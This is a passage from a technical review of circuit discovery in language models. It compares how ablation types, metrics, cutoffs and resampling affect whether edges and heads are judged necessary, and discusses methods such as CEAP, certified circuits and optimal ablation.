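| Llama, instruction-tuned, Greater-Than | 10 | 28 | 0.086 | 3 |
| Llama, instruction-tuned, IOI | 9 | 6 | 0.071 | 1 |
| Llama, IOI | 117 | 7 | 0.042 | 5 |
| Llama, IOI | 448 | 7 | 0.016 | 7 |

The first two rows show real disagreement about which edges matter. In the last row, the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one, and the index is low only because the larger circuit has 441 other edges. Both methods include the seven edges in the median circuit and differ only in how many more they include.

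For Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned model, six of the seven methods gave circuits with different edges but similar errors, 0.19 or 0.20. The circuits may all be valid alternatives, or their predictions may depend little on which edges remain, because a circuit of 10 to 28 edges leaves almost the entire model ablated. Circuit error alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once for the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small, producing 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them. About half of those edges were in at least 10% of the circuits, and at most seven were in more than 80%. The most frequent edge, from the MLP in layer 10 to the output, was in 91.5%. The searches therefore concentrated on a small part of the model, but very few edges within it appeared consistently.

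In a further experiment on GPT-2 small, they replaced the usual corrupted prompts with random noise added to the token embeddings, the vectors that represent the input words. They tried nine amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. The circuits' consistency depended on the amplitude, and the Jaccard index varied most, relative to its mean, at an amplitude of about 0.2. They recommend reporting results over a range of amplitudes. However, an edge can carry the effect of a small disturbance without carrying that of a large one, so a difference between amplitudes is not necessarily an error.

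### Filtering edges by bootstrap

One remedy is to remove unstable edges before building the circuit. Nikankin and colleagues developed their bootstrap filter after finding that some edges helped performance in some resamples and hurt it in others. Across ten resamples, the scores of 9.1% of edges changed sign for IOI in GPT-2 small, as did 6.5% for multiple-choice questions in the 500-million-parameter Qwen-2.5. These figures exclude edges with average scores very close to zero.

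In the validation data, the filter raised the circuits' task performance in all six combinations of model and task, but in four of them it made the circuits behave less like the full model. The worst case was IOI in Qwen-2.5, where the measured distance from the full model rose from 0.025 to 0.285. A researcher who wants to explain what the model does, including the parts that hurt its performance, may therefore be better off without the filter.

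The gains in performance were also less reliable on the test data, where Nikankin and colleagues combined the filter with a different algorithm for assembling the circuit. The combination beat the baseline in four of six cases. For IOI in GPT-2 small, its advantage shrank from 0.25 in validation to 0.02 on the test data. They did not report whether the filtered circuits overlapped more from one sample to the next, so the results do not show that the filter makes circuits more stable.

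Another approach is to reduce the noise in the scores themselves. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* appears to do this with CEAP, a variant of EAP-IG.

### Certifying a circuit against changes to its dataset

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, go further and offer a mathematical guarantee of stability. Their procedure works with any search method:

1. Go through the dataset and delete each example with a fixed probability p.
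2. Run the search on the examples that remain.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component appears.
4. Include a component if a statistical test shows that it would appear in more than a required share s of all such runs, and exclude it if it would be absent from more than that share.
5. Treat the other components as undecided and leave them out of the circuit.

The test includes a Bonferroni correction for the number of components. With 99.9% confidence, the guarantee covers any combination of up to r insertions, deletions and substitutions in the dataset, where

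r = log(1.5 − s) / log p, rounded down.

For image classifiers, Anani and colleagues used 50 images per class, with p = 0.6 and s = 0.95. This gives r = 1, so the guarantee covers a change to one image. For GPT-2 small, they used 100 prompts per task and deleted up to 99% of them in each run, which gave r from 8 to 59.

The theorem covers the decision to include or exclude a component, but the proof shows only that the majority of runs will stay on the same side. In the image experiments, replacing one image affects only the 40% of runs that keep it, so a component that appeared in 96% of runs could fall to 56%. It would still have a majority, but a new search on the edited dataset would leave it out because it would miss the required 95%.

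The large values of r for GPT-2 small come from using very little data in each run. With 99% deletion, a run uses one prompt on average, so even after 59 of the 100 prompts are replaced, about 55% of runs contain none of the replacements. If the code follows the formula exactly, about 37% of runs would have no prompts at all, and the result would then depend partly on what the search returns for an empty dataset. The guarantee applies only to circuits built this way and does not extend to an ordinary search on all 100 prompts.

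The certified circuits were smaller than ordinary EAP-IG circuits. On IOI, they reached 100% accuracy with 12.9% of GPT-2 small's edges, compared with 30% for EAP-IG, and on Greater-Than they needed 1%, compared with 4%. Anani and colleagues tried several combinations of p and s and reported the best one for each task, which favours their method somewhat. The method need not add much computation, because the scores for each example can be saved and reused. In the image experiments, 1,000 runs took 2.4 times as long as one.

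In ResNet-101, a standard image classifier, the certified circuits had an accuracy of 95%, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits and 78% for the full model. But Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit for crocodiles could score 100% by answering "crocodile" to every image. A circuit that beats the full model by 17 percentage points also doesn't reproduce the model's behaviour, because it correctly classifies many images that the model gets wrong.

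Anani and colleagues repeated the certification 40 times with different random seeds for 100 image classes, and the resulting circuits had a mean overlap of 0.973. This figure is not comparable with the 0.561 that Méloux and colleagues found, because all 40 repetitions started from the same 50 images per class and the seeds changed only which images each run deleted. It does show that 1,000 runs are enough to average out the randomness of the procedure. Repeating the search on different data is a better test of stability. When Anani and colleagues did this with images from other datasets, the certified circuits generally overlapped more than ordinary ones, except on a set of objects from outside the classifier's categories, where both kinds varied widely.

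### Stable but wrong, unstable but needed

A search can return the same wrong circuit on every resample. In the two Llama models, the subject-verb circuits were the most stable under bootstrap, with overlaps of 0.66 and 0.69, but they disagreed with the full model on at least 75% of prompts. The Greater-Than circuits were much less stable but disagreed on only 21%. Systematic errors, such as the coding mistake Huang found, also survive resampling.

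Stability is also only loosely related to importance. In *CIRCUS*, the rank correlation between how often an edge survived across pruning settings and its estimated ablation effect was 0.29. *CIRCUS* adapts stability selection (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2010), which finds variables that a model keeps selecting across different subsets of the data. *CIRCUS* varies the pruning settings rather than the data, so it loses the original method's control over the rate of false discoveries.

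Requiring edges to survive resampling can also remove parts that the model needs. If either of two edges can do the same job and the search picks each one in half the resamples, neither survives 80% of the time, although every circuit contains one of them. Statisticians have the same problem when variables are closely correlated, and *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) calls it "vote splitting". *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) deals with it by counting how often the method selects any member of a group of correlated variables. A circuit researcher could likewise count how often either edge appears, but would first have to find out that the two are interchangeable, for example by ablating them together.

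Bayat Makou and colleagues found that a strict survival rule removes useful edges. They searched for circuits in five sets of copying prompts, four containing words of different frequencies and one mixed. The edges that appeared in all five circuits recovered only 14% to 71% of the full circuits' accuracy, with the lowest share in the largest model. Adding the edges that appeared in three or four circuits recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy in every model except the smallest, for which the researchers considered the estimate too unstable to use.

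For this reason, they recommend repeating the search and keeping the edges selected in most runs. On images, however, Anani and colleagues found that requiring 95% agreement gave higher accuracy than a majority vote. But their accuracy measure rewards a circuit for favouring its own class, so this result is weaker evidence about which edges the model needs. When components are redundant, a majority rule seems safer, although it can still miss an edge that has several substitutes.

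Circuits with different edges can also perform equally well. In Pythia-1.4b, the largest model that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied, only 21–27% of edges recurred in all three searches on separate samples of the same kind of prompt. But across all five models, a circuit found on one sample was about as accurate on another sample's test prompts, with ratios between 0.99 and 1.02, so low overlap does not show that a circuit will fail on new prompts.

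*Explanation Multiplicity* reports a less reassuring result for IOI in GPT-2 small. Knowing which prompts one circuit got right barely helped predict which prompts another would get right. Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Those circuits came from different metrics, ablations and search methods, and the smallest were right only about half the time. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only the prompts, so their result is more relevant to resampling. But they compared average accuracy between samples, and two circuits can have the same accuracy while making different mistakes.

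The Jaccard index also counts every edge equally, a weakness that Méloux and colleagues acknowledge. In the earlier example, two circuits had an overlap of 0.76 because they disagreed about edges close to the cutoff. Weighting each edge by its true effect would raise the overlap to 0.84, above the proposed bar. Conversely, two circuits of 100 edges that differ in one edge have an index of 0.98, but if the answer reaches the output only through that edge, only one of the circuits works. A researcher can check for this by testing each resampled circuit on held-out prompts and reporting its performance alongside the overlap.

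Resampling, like a confidence interval over prompts, doesn't account for the researcher's other choices. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, when circuit size could vary, 73% of pairs of analyses led to different statements about the circuit. Fixing the sample of prompts reduced this by less than 0.1 percentage points, while fixing the metric reduced it by about 14 points.

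## Whether the verdict survives a change of metric, ablation or cutoff

A researcher has to pick a metric, an ablation and a cutoff before judging any drop. Another researcher could make different but equally reasonable choices and reach the opposite verdict on the same component. The verdict may be unreliable, or both verdicts may be right because the researchers asked different questions. For example, a head can help the model choose "Mary" over "John" without helping it predict that a name comes next.

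Few studies show that a necessity verdict flips, meaning that a component passes under one method and fails under another. Many show only that a score changed, for example that a circuit recovers 87% of the model's performance under one ablation and much less under another. Some show only that the ranking of components changed.

### Six choices behind one score

Miller and colleagues set out the problem in 2024 by breaking an ablation experiment into six choices:

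| Choice | Options | Test of the IOI circuit by Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the parts | Heads and MLP layers, neurons, learned features | Heads |
| Unit of ablation | Whole components (nodes), edges, full paths from input to output | Nodes |
| Replacement value | Zero, mean, resampled, noise | Mean |
| Token positions | All, or only those the circuit specifies | Those specified |
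| Direction | Damage a normal run, or repair a corrupted one | Damage a normal run |
| Target | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

Wang and colleagues reported that the IOI circuit recovers 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead of nodes, the score rose substantially. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, and the difference was clear for nodes (p = 0.00001) but not significant for edges. Ablating at every token position also lowered the score. The version that best matches the original hypothesis, with edges at specified positions, had a median score well over 100%.

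A score above 100% means that the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does. This can happen when the ablation removes parts that reduce the model's preference for that name. Like a score below 100%, it shows that the circuit's behaviour differs from the model's.

The score also rose steadily with the number of prompts used to calculate the mean. Wang and colleagues had used about seven per template. An average over so few prompts probably still reflects the particular names in them, so it acts partly like a resampled value.

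The result also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 85%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 500%, which average 288%. Division by numbers close to zero probably explains why some prompts in the IOI data scored tens of thousands of percent, but it does not explain the whole spread, because the middle half of the prompts still covered a range of up to 50 percentage points.

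Two other circuits were similarly sensitive to the type of ablation. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges, the Docstring circuit predicted the right variable name much more often under mean ablation than under resampling. The Sports Players circuit, in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean ablation of the whole model reduced accuracy to chance, about 33%. Resampling reduced it to 0%, both for the whole model and for the circuit, because the corrupted prompt always named an athlete from a different sport, which pushed the model towards that sport. Shi and colleagues found that ablating a circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model under token replacement, but not under zero ablation.

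All these results concern the score of a whole circuit. Miller and colleagues suggest that Wang and colleagues might have included different edges if they had used other methods. This is plausible, but these experiments did not test it.

### An edge that only one ablation makes necessary

The verdict flips in one of the compiled Tracr models, which computes the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter x. The program uses the edge from the input to the second-layer attention head only to read each token's position. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the edge counts as necessary. Resampling substitutes the same information from another prompt, because the third token is third in both prompts, so the edge then counts as unnecessary.

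Conmy and colleagues counted this edge as part of the true circuit but searched for the circuit with methods based on resampling. ACDC and two other search methods therefore appeared inaccurate. When Miller and colleagues also used resampling to define the true circuit, and ran all three methods with edge ablation, each recovered the circuit perfectly.

This strongly supports the view that the two ablations measure different things, because the program is known and each verdict follows from it. However, the model is tiny, and its program has none of the redundancy or small stray effects that make verdicts difficult in trained models.

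### How metrics can put the same heads in a different order

The choice of metric can cause the same kind of reversal. Suppose that after an IOI prompt a model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.49, "John" 0.014, "the" 0.25 and "a" 0.246. The logit difference between the names is 3.56, as in GPT-2 small. Consider three invented heads:

- Ablating head A lowers Mary's logit by 0.5 and raises John's by 0.5.
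- Ablating head B lowers both names' logits by 1.
- Ablating head C shifts probability from "a" to "the", which end up at 0.096 and 0.40.

| Head | Drop in logit difference | Drop in P(Mary) | KL divergence | Top prediction after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.035 | Mary |
| B | 0 | 0.23 | 0.120 | the |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.114 | Mary |

Only head A matters by logit difference. By probability, head B matters most, followed by head A. Head C matters more than head A by KL divergence, and only head B matters by accuracy over all tokens. All these results are valid because the heads have different effects. Head A chooses between the names, head B makes the model predict a name, and head C affects only the non-name alternatives.

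Metrics can disagree even about a single question. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) gives a formula that explains why. For small changes,

KL ≈ ½ Varₚ(δ)

where δ is the change in each token's logit and the variance weights each token by its original probability. KL divergence therefore hardly registers a change to an improbable token. In the example, lowering Mary's logit by 1 and raising John's by 1 both cut the logit difference by exactly 1. The first gives a KL divergence of 0.119 and the second only 0.010. With τ at 0.0575, one of the values that Conmy and colleagues used for IOI, ACDC would keep an edge with the first effect and delete one with the second.

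Accuracy can also reverse the ranking of two heads, because it depends on how close each prompt is to a wrong answer. If ablating one head lowers the logit difference by 2 on a prompt where it was 6, the model still answers correctly. Ablating another head might lower it by only 1.2, but cause an error because the logit difference on that prompt was 1.

### Comparisons of metrics on trained models

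Zhang and Nanda compared metrics on 500 IOI prompts by restoring GPT-2 small's heads one at a time in a corrupted run. This tests whether a head can repair the behaviour, not whether the behaviour depends on it. With token replacement, logit difference detected seven of the 13 heads in the main groups of the IOI circuit. Probability detected six and missed head 11.10, one of the two that push against the right answer.

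Probability missed head 11.10 because the right name had a probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no head could lower it by more than that. Detection required a fall of about 0.027, and head 11.10 caused one of 0.022. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the starting probability was 0.0005, and the metric missed both opposing heads, while logit difference still detected them. This looks more like a defect in the metric than a difference in what it is meant to measure, since researchers who use probability do not usually mean to exclude heads that lower it.

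They also found a reversed ranking in GPT-2 XL, a larger model, when it recalled facts such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. They corrupted the subject's name with random noise, then restored MLP layers. Measured by probability, the total effect at the name's last token was 1.74 times that at its middle tokens. Measured by logit difference, the ratio was 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger effect. The results also depended on which words they corrupted. When they changed the second mention of the repeated name in the IOI task, they missed most of the circuit's three name movers, but changing the other two names revealed all three under almost every method.

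They recommend logit difference, and most later work agrees. But Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a corrupted model often puts a high probability on the wrong answer, so any intervention that broadly damages the model can appear to help by lowering that answer's score. They suggest checking the scores of the right and wrong answers separately and calculating several metrics, which takes little extra compute because one run of the model supplies them all.

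More recent studies mostly confirm that accuracy is the metric to avoid. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports two model-task pairs in which an ablation shrank the right answer's lead but rarely changed the top prediction. Huang chose log-probability over accuracy because accuracy can miss such effects.

Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, reports a more extreme disagreement between metrics. Xu ablated a group of heads in a one-billion-parameter Pythia model and compared the damage with that from ablating five random groups. The damage was 1.95 standard deviations above the control average when measured by loss, and 52.5 when measured by the right token's logit. Xu concludes that later parts of the model partly reconstruct what the ablated heads contributed, which limits the damage to the loss. Another possible explanation is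 that the ablation lowered every token's logit by the same amount, which would change the right token's logit without changing any prediction. Measuring the logit difference would help distinguish these explanations.

Both figures also rely on a standard deviation estimated from only five controls. The verdict was the same under either metric, partly because Xu's rule is lenient. All the changes must be in the harmful direction, but only one metric has to stand out clearly from the controls, by at least about 1.8 standard deviations.

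The circuit-finding benchmark *MIB* (2025) reports two scores based on logit difference. The first measures how well a circuit performs the task, and the second measures how far its performance is from the full model's in either direction. Both combine results from several circuit sizes, so neither depends on a single cutoff. The two scores can rank methods differently. For example, the bootstrap filter that Nikankin and colleagues tested on this benchmark improved the first score for IOI circuits in GPT-2 small but worsened the second.

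KL divergence is also prone to numerical error. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports that rounding gave some tokens a probability of exactly zero in Pythia-160m, which made the divergence infinite. Where the divergence could be calculated, the conclusions were much the same as with other metrics. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) found that between 54% and 81% of edge scores were negative or more than 10% off in three of the four settings it tested. Most of the errors affected scores below about 0.000001, so they changed which small edges passed a cutoff but had little effect on the ranking of the largest. Most published values of τ are far higher, although Bayat Makou and colleagues included 0.000001 in their sweep.

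### How often different ablations agree

Different ablations can also give the same head different drops. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into an average, which mean ablation preserves, and a part that varies with the prompt. Suppose a head adds 1 logit in favour of the right name and its average contribution over the reference prompts is zero. Mean ablation gives a drop of 1, while resampling from a prompt with the names swapped inserts −1 and gives a drop of 2. With a cutoff of 1.5, the head counts as necessary only under resampling.

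Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found close agreement between zero and mean ablation. They studied six tasks in five models with two to four billion parameters. For each task, they ablated the heads and MLP layers that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the examples. They calculated necessity by subtracting the accuracy lost when ablating a matched random set from the accuracy lost when ablating the circuit, then dividing by the intact model's accuracy. Across the 30 combinations of model and task, the correlation between the two ablations was between 0.91 and 0.97. For circuits found with EAP-IG, average necessity was 0.56 under zero ablation and 0.59 under mean ablation.

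The method used to find the circuit made much more difference. Li and Subramani also used relevance patching, which replaces the ordinary gradient with a modified one. Its circuits had an average necessity of only 0.11 under zero ablation. Their Jaccard overlap with the EAP-IG circuits for the same task was 0.23, lower than the 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks.

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar agreement for a group of five heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Zero ablation of these heads lowered performance on school mathematics problems by 40.6%, and mean ablation lowered it by 36.3%. Ablating five random heads lowered it by about 6%. Both ablations would lead to the same verdict under any reasonable cutoff.

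Both studies tested groups of components with large effects, where agreement is easiest. Individual components, many with small effects, are harder to rank consistently. Li and Janson scored every attention head and MLP layer in GPT-2 small on IOI, using both zero ablation and resampling from matched prompts with different names. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.59.

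Whole circuits can also fail completely under an ablation that wasn't used to find them. *Circuit Condensation* found its circuits with resample ablation. Under mean ablation, a 512-edge Docstring circuit in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92, but one of the same size in Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00. The paper suggests that sensitivity increases with the share of edges ablated, which would make the smallest circuits the least robust.

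Bayat Makou and colleagues reached a conclusion that depended on the type of ablation. They tested whether edges found on words of a certain frequency helped more with those words than with others. Resampling showed a small advantage that was significant in every model (p ≤ 0.028). The advantage was not significant in any model under mean ablation (p between 0.09 and 0.21), and it vanished under zero ablation. They conclude that it came from the resampled values rather than from specialised edges. The mean-ablation result supports this less than it seems to, because the edges common to all the circuits had almost no accuracy on their own in the larger models. Also, finding a significant advantage under one ablation but not another does not test the difference between the two.

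Agreement between ablations would not guarantee a correct result either. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) builds rivals to a reference circuit, equal in size, by swapping some of its components for ones it excludes. Under resampling, mean and zero ablation alike, the circuit with the better faithfulness score sometimes performed worse on held-out prompts.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson try to choose the replacement value by principle instead of convention. They define a component's importance by how well the model could perform without it. An ablation can harm performance by deleting information the model needs or by inserting misleading information, which they call spoofing. For example, replacing "Mary" with a resampled name removes the original name and also passes a wrong one to later components. They argue that only deletion should count towards a component's importance.

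Their solution is to replace the component's output with the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises g(a), where g(a) = E[L(Mₐ(X), M(X))]

Here M(X) is the full model's prediction on prompt X, Mₐ(X) is its prediction with the component fixed at a, and L is a measure of the difference between the two predictions, such as KL divergence. In practice, a starts at the component's mean output and is adjusted by gradient descent.

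No other replacement that is independent of the prompt can give a smaller average loss. Zero and mean ablation each use a particular constant, so their losses are values of g(a) and cannot be below its minimum. Resampling from an unrelated prompt uses a random constant, so its average loss is an average of values of g(a) and cannot be below the minimum either. The proof does not cover resampling from a matched prompt, because that replacement can retain information about the original.

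For the median component on IOI, the loss under optimal ablation was 18% of the loss under resampling from unrelated prompts. By Li and Janson's reasoning, spoofing accounted for the other 82%. The component ranking from optimal ablation was also the closest to the ranking from matched prompts, with a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.83 for mean ablation.

The choice of ablation affects how good a circuit looks. Under optimal ablation, the hand-found IOI circuit is close to the best of its size, since the best circuit found in a search with the same number of edges had a loss only 29% lower. Under the other ablations it is far from the best, since even circuits with fewer edges had losses 84–85% lower.

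Optimal ablation measures something well defined, but researchers still have to decide whether it is what they want to measure. The best constant can still carry information that all the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a name. If "Mary" were the right answer to most of the prompts, the constant could even push the model towards "Mary". The constant also depends on the loss function and the prompts, so a researcher should fit it on one set of prompts and measure the drop on another. Drops are smaller than under mean ablation, so a cutoff that suits mean ablation will reject more components. The best constants also change with the circuit, so ACDC would need to refit them for every edge it tests, which takes too much computation.

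### Varying the cutoff

*CIRCUS* tests which edges of an attribution graph survive a change of cutoff. The graph's nodes are features that an auxiliary model has learned to recognise, and its edges are estimates of the features' direct effects on each other. *CIRCUS* prunes the graph with several combinations of a node cutoff and an edge cutoff, and keeps the edges that remain under every combination.

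Repeating the analysis with different cutoffs adds nothing if each setting is stricter than the last on both nodes and edges, because the edges found in all of them are then just those found by the strictest. *CIRCUS* avoids this by making some settings strict on nodes and loose on edges, and others the reverse. With nine such settings, the circuits had an average overlap of 0.33 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 in Llama-3.2-1B.

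The paper reports that the edges common to all settings were about 40 times fewer than the edges found by at least one, but retained a comparable share of the graph's influence. With nine settings, the common edges retained 81% in Gemma and 89% in Llama. This is tentative evidence that most edges in a loosely pruned circuit are dispensable. The edge counts that match the factor of 40 come from three successively stricter settings, so this compares only a strict cutoff with a loose one. The measure of influence is also hard to interpret, because for those three settings the common edges supposedly hold 78% of the total and a separate group of less stable edges holds 45%, which adds up to more than 100%.

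An intervention gives better evidence. On 20 prompts, the researcher replaced the values of features in the common circuit with their values on a prompt that had a different answer. This moved the output 57% as far towards that answer as replacing every feature found under any setting did. Replacing an equal number of random features moved it 20% as far. The common circuit therefore matters more than its size suggests, but it leaves out much of the effect.

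Surviving these cutoffs also doesn't show whether an edge would survive other changes to the method, because every cutoff setting prunes the same graph. When Méloux and colleagues varied several parts of the method at once, at most seven edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

### Whether a clear question picks out one ablation

Miller and colleagues wrote that there is often no clearly correct method. In an online discussion of their study, a reader objected that one kind of ablation is correct if the researcher states the question clearly enough. The reader gave the example that a researcher should use zero ablation to ask how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch. Miller and colleagues agreed, and said they had meant this when they wrote that the ablation partly determines the task.

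The reader and the authors still disagreed about mean ablation. The reader saw it only as a substitute for resampling that takes less compute. The authors answered that both take the same amount of compute, and that a single resampled prompt biases the model towards one particular wrong output. The reader replied that, ideally, one would average the results over all corrupted prompts.

That ideal can differ from mean ablation because models are not linear. Suppose the rest of the model gives "Mary" a lead of 2 logits over "John", and that on corrupted prompts a head adds 3 logits to that lead half the time and subtracts 3 the other half. Mean ablation replaces the head's contribution with its average, zero, so "Mary" has a probability of 0.88 in a choice between the two names. Resampling gives probabilities of 0.99 and 0.27, which average 0.63. The average logit difference is 2 under both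 methods. Whether two ablations agree can therefore depend on the metric.

The reader's argument works well for some choices. In the Tracr model, the choice between zero ablation and resampling depends on whether a token's position is treated as part of the task. Similarly, the choice between logit difference and log-probability depends on whether the study is about choosing between names or predicting a name. But no question should have an answer that depends on whether a mean comes from seven prompts or 100, or on how a computer rounds small probabilities, so a verdict that changes with either is unreliable. Huang's two ways of zeroing a head had none of their top five heads in common, but one of them was a coding error, so that disagreement doesn't come from asking different questions either.

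*CircuitKIT* reports a circuit's scores separately for several ablations and corruptions, so readers can see how much the choice matters. This cannot show whether a difference arises because the ablations or corruptions measure different things or because the method is faulty.

An experiment could separate the two by having several teams judge the same components:

1. Write down two or more exact claims in advance, such as "this head helps the model choose between the names" and "this head helps the model predict a name", with a rule for how large an effect must be to count.
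2. Ask each team to choose the ablation and metric that it thinks each claim requires, without seeing the others' choices.
3. Have every team test all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on the same prompts, with confidence intervals that allow for shared templates, and mark each head as necessary, negligible or undecided.
4. Compare how often teams contradict each other on the same claim with how often verdicts differ between claims.
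5. Repeat the test on compiled models, where the right answers are known.

If verdicts reverse because teams are asking different questions, most reversals should occur when teams test different claims, and teams testing the same claim should rarely contradict each other. If verdicts are unreliable, contradictions should be almost as common when teams test the same claim. Teams may well agree about heads with large effects but contradict each other about heads with effects near the cutoff.

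## Whether differences between prompts are noise or different mechanisms

Averaging an ablation drop over prompts makes sense if the model handles all of them the same way. If it uses different mechanisms for different kinds of prompt, the average mixes largely unrelated quantities.

Suppose that ablating a head causes a drop of 1.0 logit on every prompt from one template and no drop on prompts from nine others. With equal numbers of prompts from each template, the mean drop is 0.1, although no template has a drop of that size. The mean also depends on the mix of prompts. It would be 0.5 if half of them came from the sensitive template, and zero if the researcher had left that template out.

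A confidence interval doesn't show that the head matters for one template and not for the others. With 100 prompts per template, the interval is 0.08 to 0.12 logits if we treat all 1,000 prompts as independent, so the head easily passes the 1% cutoff of 0.036. If we allow for variation between the ten templates, the interval is −0.13 to 0.33, which extends to both sides of the cutoff, so we can't tell whether the head passes.

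One mechanism can contribute more on some prompts than on others, so a difference in drops between templates does not by itself show different mechanisms. Researchers also have to rule out noise in the circuit search and distortions from the scoring method.

### Reducing the noise in edge scores

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher distinguish three kinds of variance. Resampling variance, which Méloux and colleagues measured by bootstrap, is how much a circuit changes when researchers draw new prompts from the same source. Rephrasing variance is how much it changes when they reword the prompts. Sample-wise variance is how much a circuit's faithfulness to the model varies from prompt to prompt.

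Wu and colleagues trace part of the resampling variance to the way EAP-IG scores edges. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an edge's value by the average of K gradients, taken at equal steps from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. This gives every step equal weight, even if the edge's value hardly changed during some of them. Their own method, CEAP (conductance-based edge attribution patching), multiplies each gradient by the change during that step:

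EAP-IG score = (a_K − a₀) × (g₀ + g₁ + … + g_{K−1})/K

CEAP score = g₀(a₁ − a₀) + g₁(a₂ − a₁) + … + g_{K−1}(a_K − a_{K−1})

Here aₖ is the edge's value after k steps and gₖ is the gradient at that point. Edges carry vectors, so both methods add up the scores of all the entries.

An example adapted from their proof shows how the two scores can differ. Suppose an edge's value rises by 1/3, 1 and 1/3 over three steps, and the gradients are 1, 0 and 1. The edge changes the metric by 2/3, which is also its CEAP score. EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 5/3 by the average gradient of 2/3, for a score of 1.11. If a second edge has a constant gradient and changes the metric by 1, both methods give it a score of 1. EAP-IG therefore ranks the first edge above the second, although the first changes the metric less.

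Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP ranks edges correctly whenever the metric is a sum of separate branches, one for each edge. Transformers don't satisfy this condition, because later components combine the outputs of earlier ones, so the experiments matter more than the proof. For subject-verb agreement, IOI and Greater-Than, they compared the circuits from four sets of 1,000 prompts in two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models.

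CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, but they did not consistently reproduce the model more faithfully. CEAP therefore seems to make the choice of edges less noisy, but it does not necessarily find a better circuit.

### Extreme scores on single prompts

A circuit can reproduce the model well on average but score very badly on a few prompts. Wu and colleagues argue that these extreme scores are largely benign, rather than a sign that those prompts rely on a different mechanism.

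They define the model's effect on a prompt, Q, as its score on the clean prompt minus its score on the corrupted one. The unfaithfulness of a circuit is

U = |1 − Q(circuit)/Q(model)|

so zero is a perfect match. On one subject-verb prompt in GPT-2 small, U was 0.267 for a circuit of 31 edges and shot up to about 80 for a larger one.

Most of this comes from dividing by a small number, which probably also explains the extreme IOI percentages that Miller and colleagues found. The metric in this task is a difference between two probabilities, so the circuit's score and the model's can differ by at most 2. U can therefore reach 80 only if the model's own effect is 0.025 or less. With invented numbers, a model effect of 0.001 and a circuit effect of 0.021 give a U of 20 from a gap of only 0.02, while effects of 0.50 and 0.40 give a U of 0.2 from a gap five times as large.

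The good score at 31 edges may also have been luck, because even a poor circuit can happen to match the model on a single prompt. Wu and colleagues therefore also calculate a "pessimistic" score for each circuit size, the worst value of U at that size or any larger one.

Prompts on which the model had a small effect tended to have the worst unfaithfulness but the smallest absolute gaps. This was true even when Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt, so averaging over unlike prompts was not the cause. For that check, they left out prompts in the top 30% of each template's range of effects. In Greater-Than, however, the absolute gap first grew with the model's effect and then shrank.

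They also found that a circuit of a given size captured a smaller share of the total edge scores on prompts with small effects. They attribute this to what they call selective contribution scaling, in which the strongest edges contribute much more when the model's effect is large, while the many weak edges contribute only slightly more. The weak edges therefore account for more of the total on prompts with small effects, and a small circuit leaves them out. So prompts can rely on the same edges but differ in how strongly those edges contribute.

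For a set of prompts, Wu and colleagues recommend adding up the effects before dividing, which gives little weight to prompts where the model's effect is close to zero. This is sensible for an overall score, but it can hide real failures. The effect may be small because two large contributions cancel, and a circuit that includes only one of them would be badly wrong. Reporting the gap in logits or probability as well would reveal this. Ablation drops measured in logits don't require division, unlike drops expressed as a percentage of each prompt's intact score.

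### Circuits that differ between templates

Wu and colleagues think that variance from rephrasing reflects something real about the model rather than noise. They used CEAP to find a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts and compared every pair of circuits. In GPT-2 small, the subject-verb templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits within each group and hardly any across groups. Noise in the search probably doesn't explain this, since it would have lowered the overlap within the groups too.

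One possible reason is the position in the template of the noun that determines the verb. In some prompts, such as "The teachers the parent", it is the last word. In others, such as "The senators like to watch television shows and", it comes much earlier, so the model has to carry information about it to the end of the prompt. If the two groups follow this division, the model may move the information differently in each group but decide between singular and plural in the same way.

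The results for the other tasks are less clear. Wu and colleagues grouped the Greater-Than prompts by the tens digit of the year, and the circuits changed gradually from one group to the next. For IOI in GPT-2 small, mean unfaithfulness stayed above 0.2 even with 6,000 edges, about 20% of the model, so those circuits are weaker evidence of how the model works.

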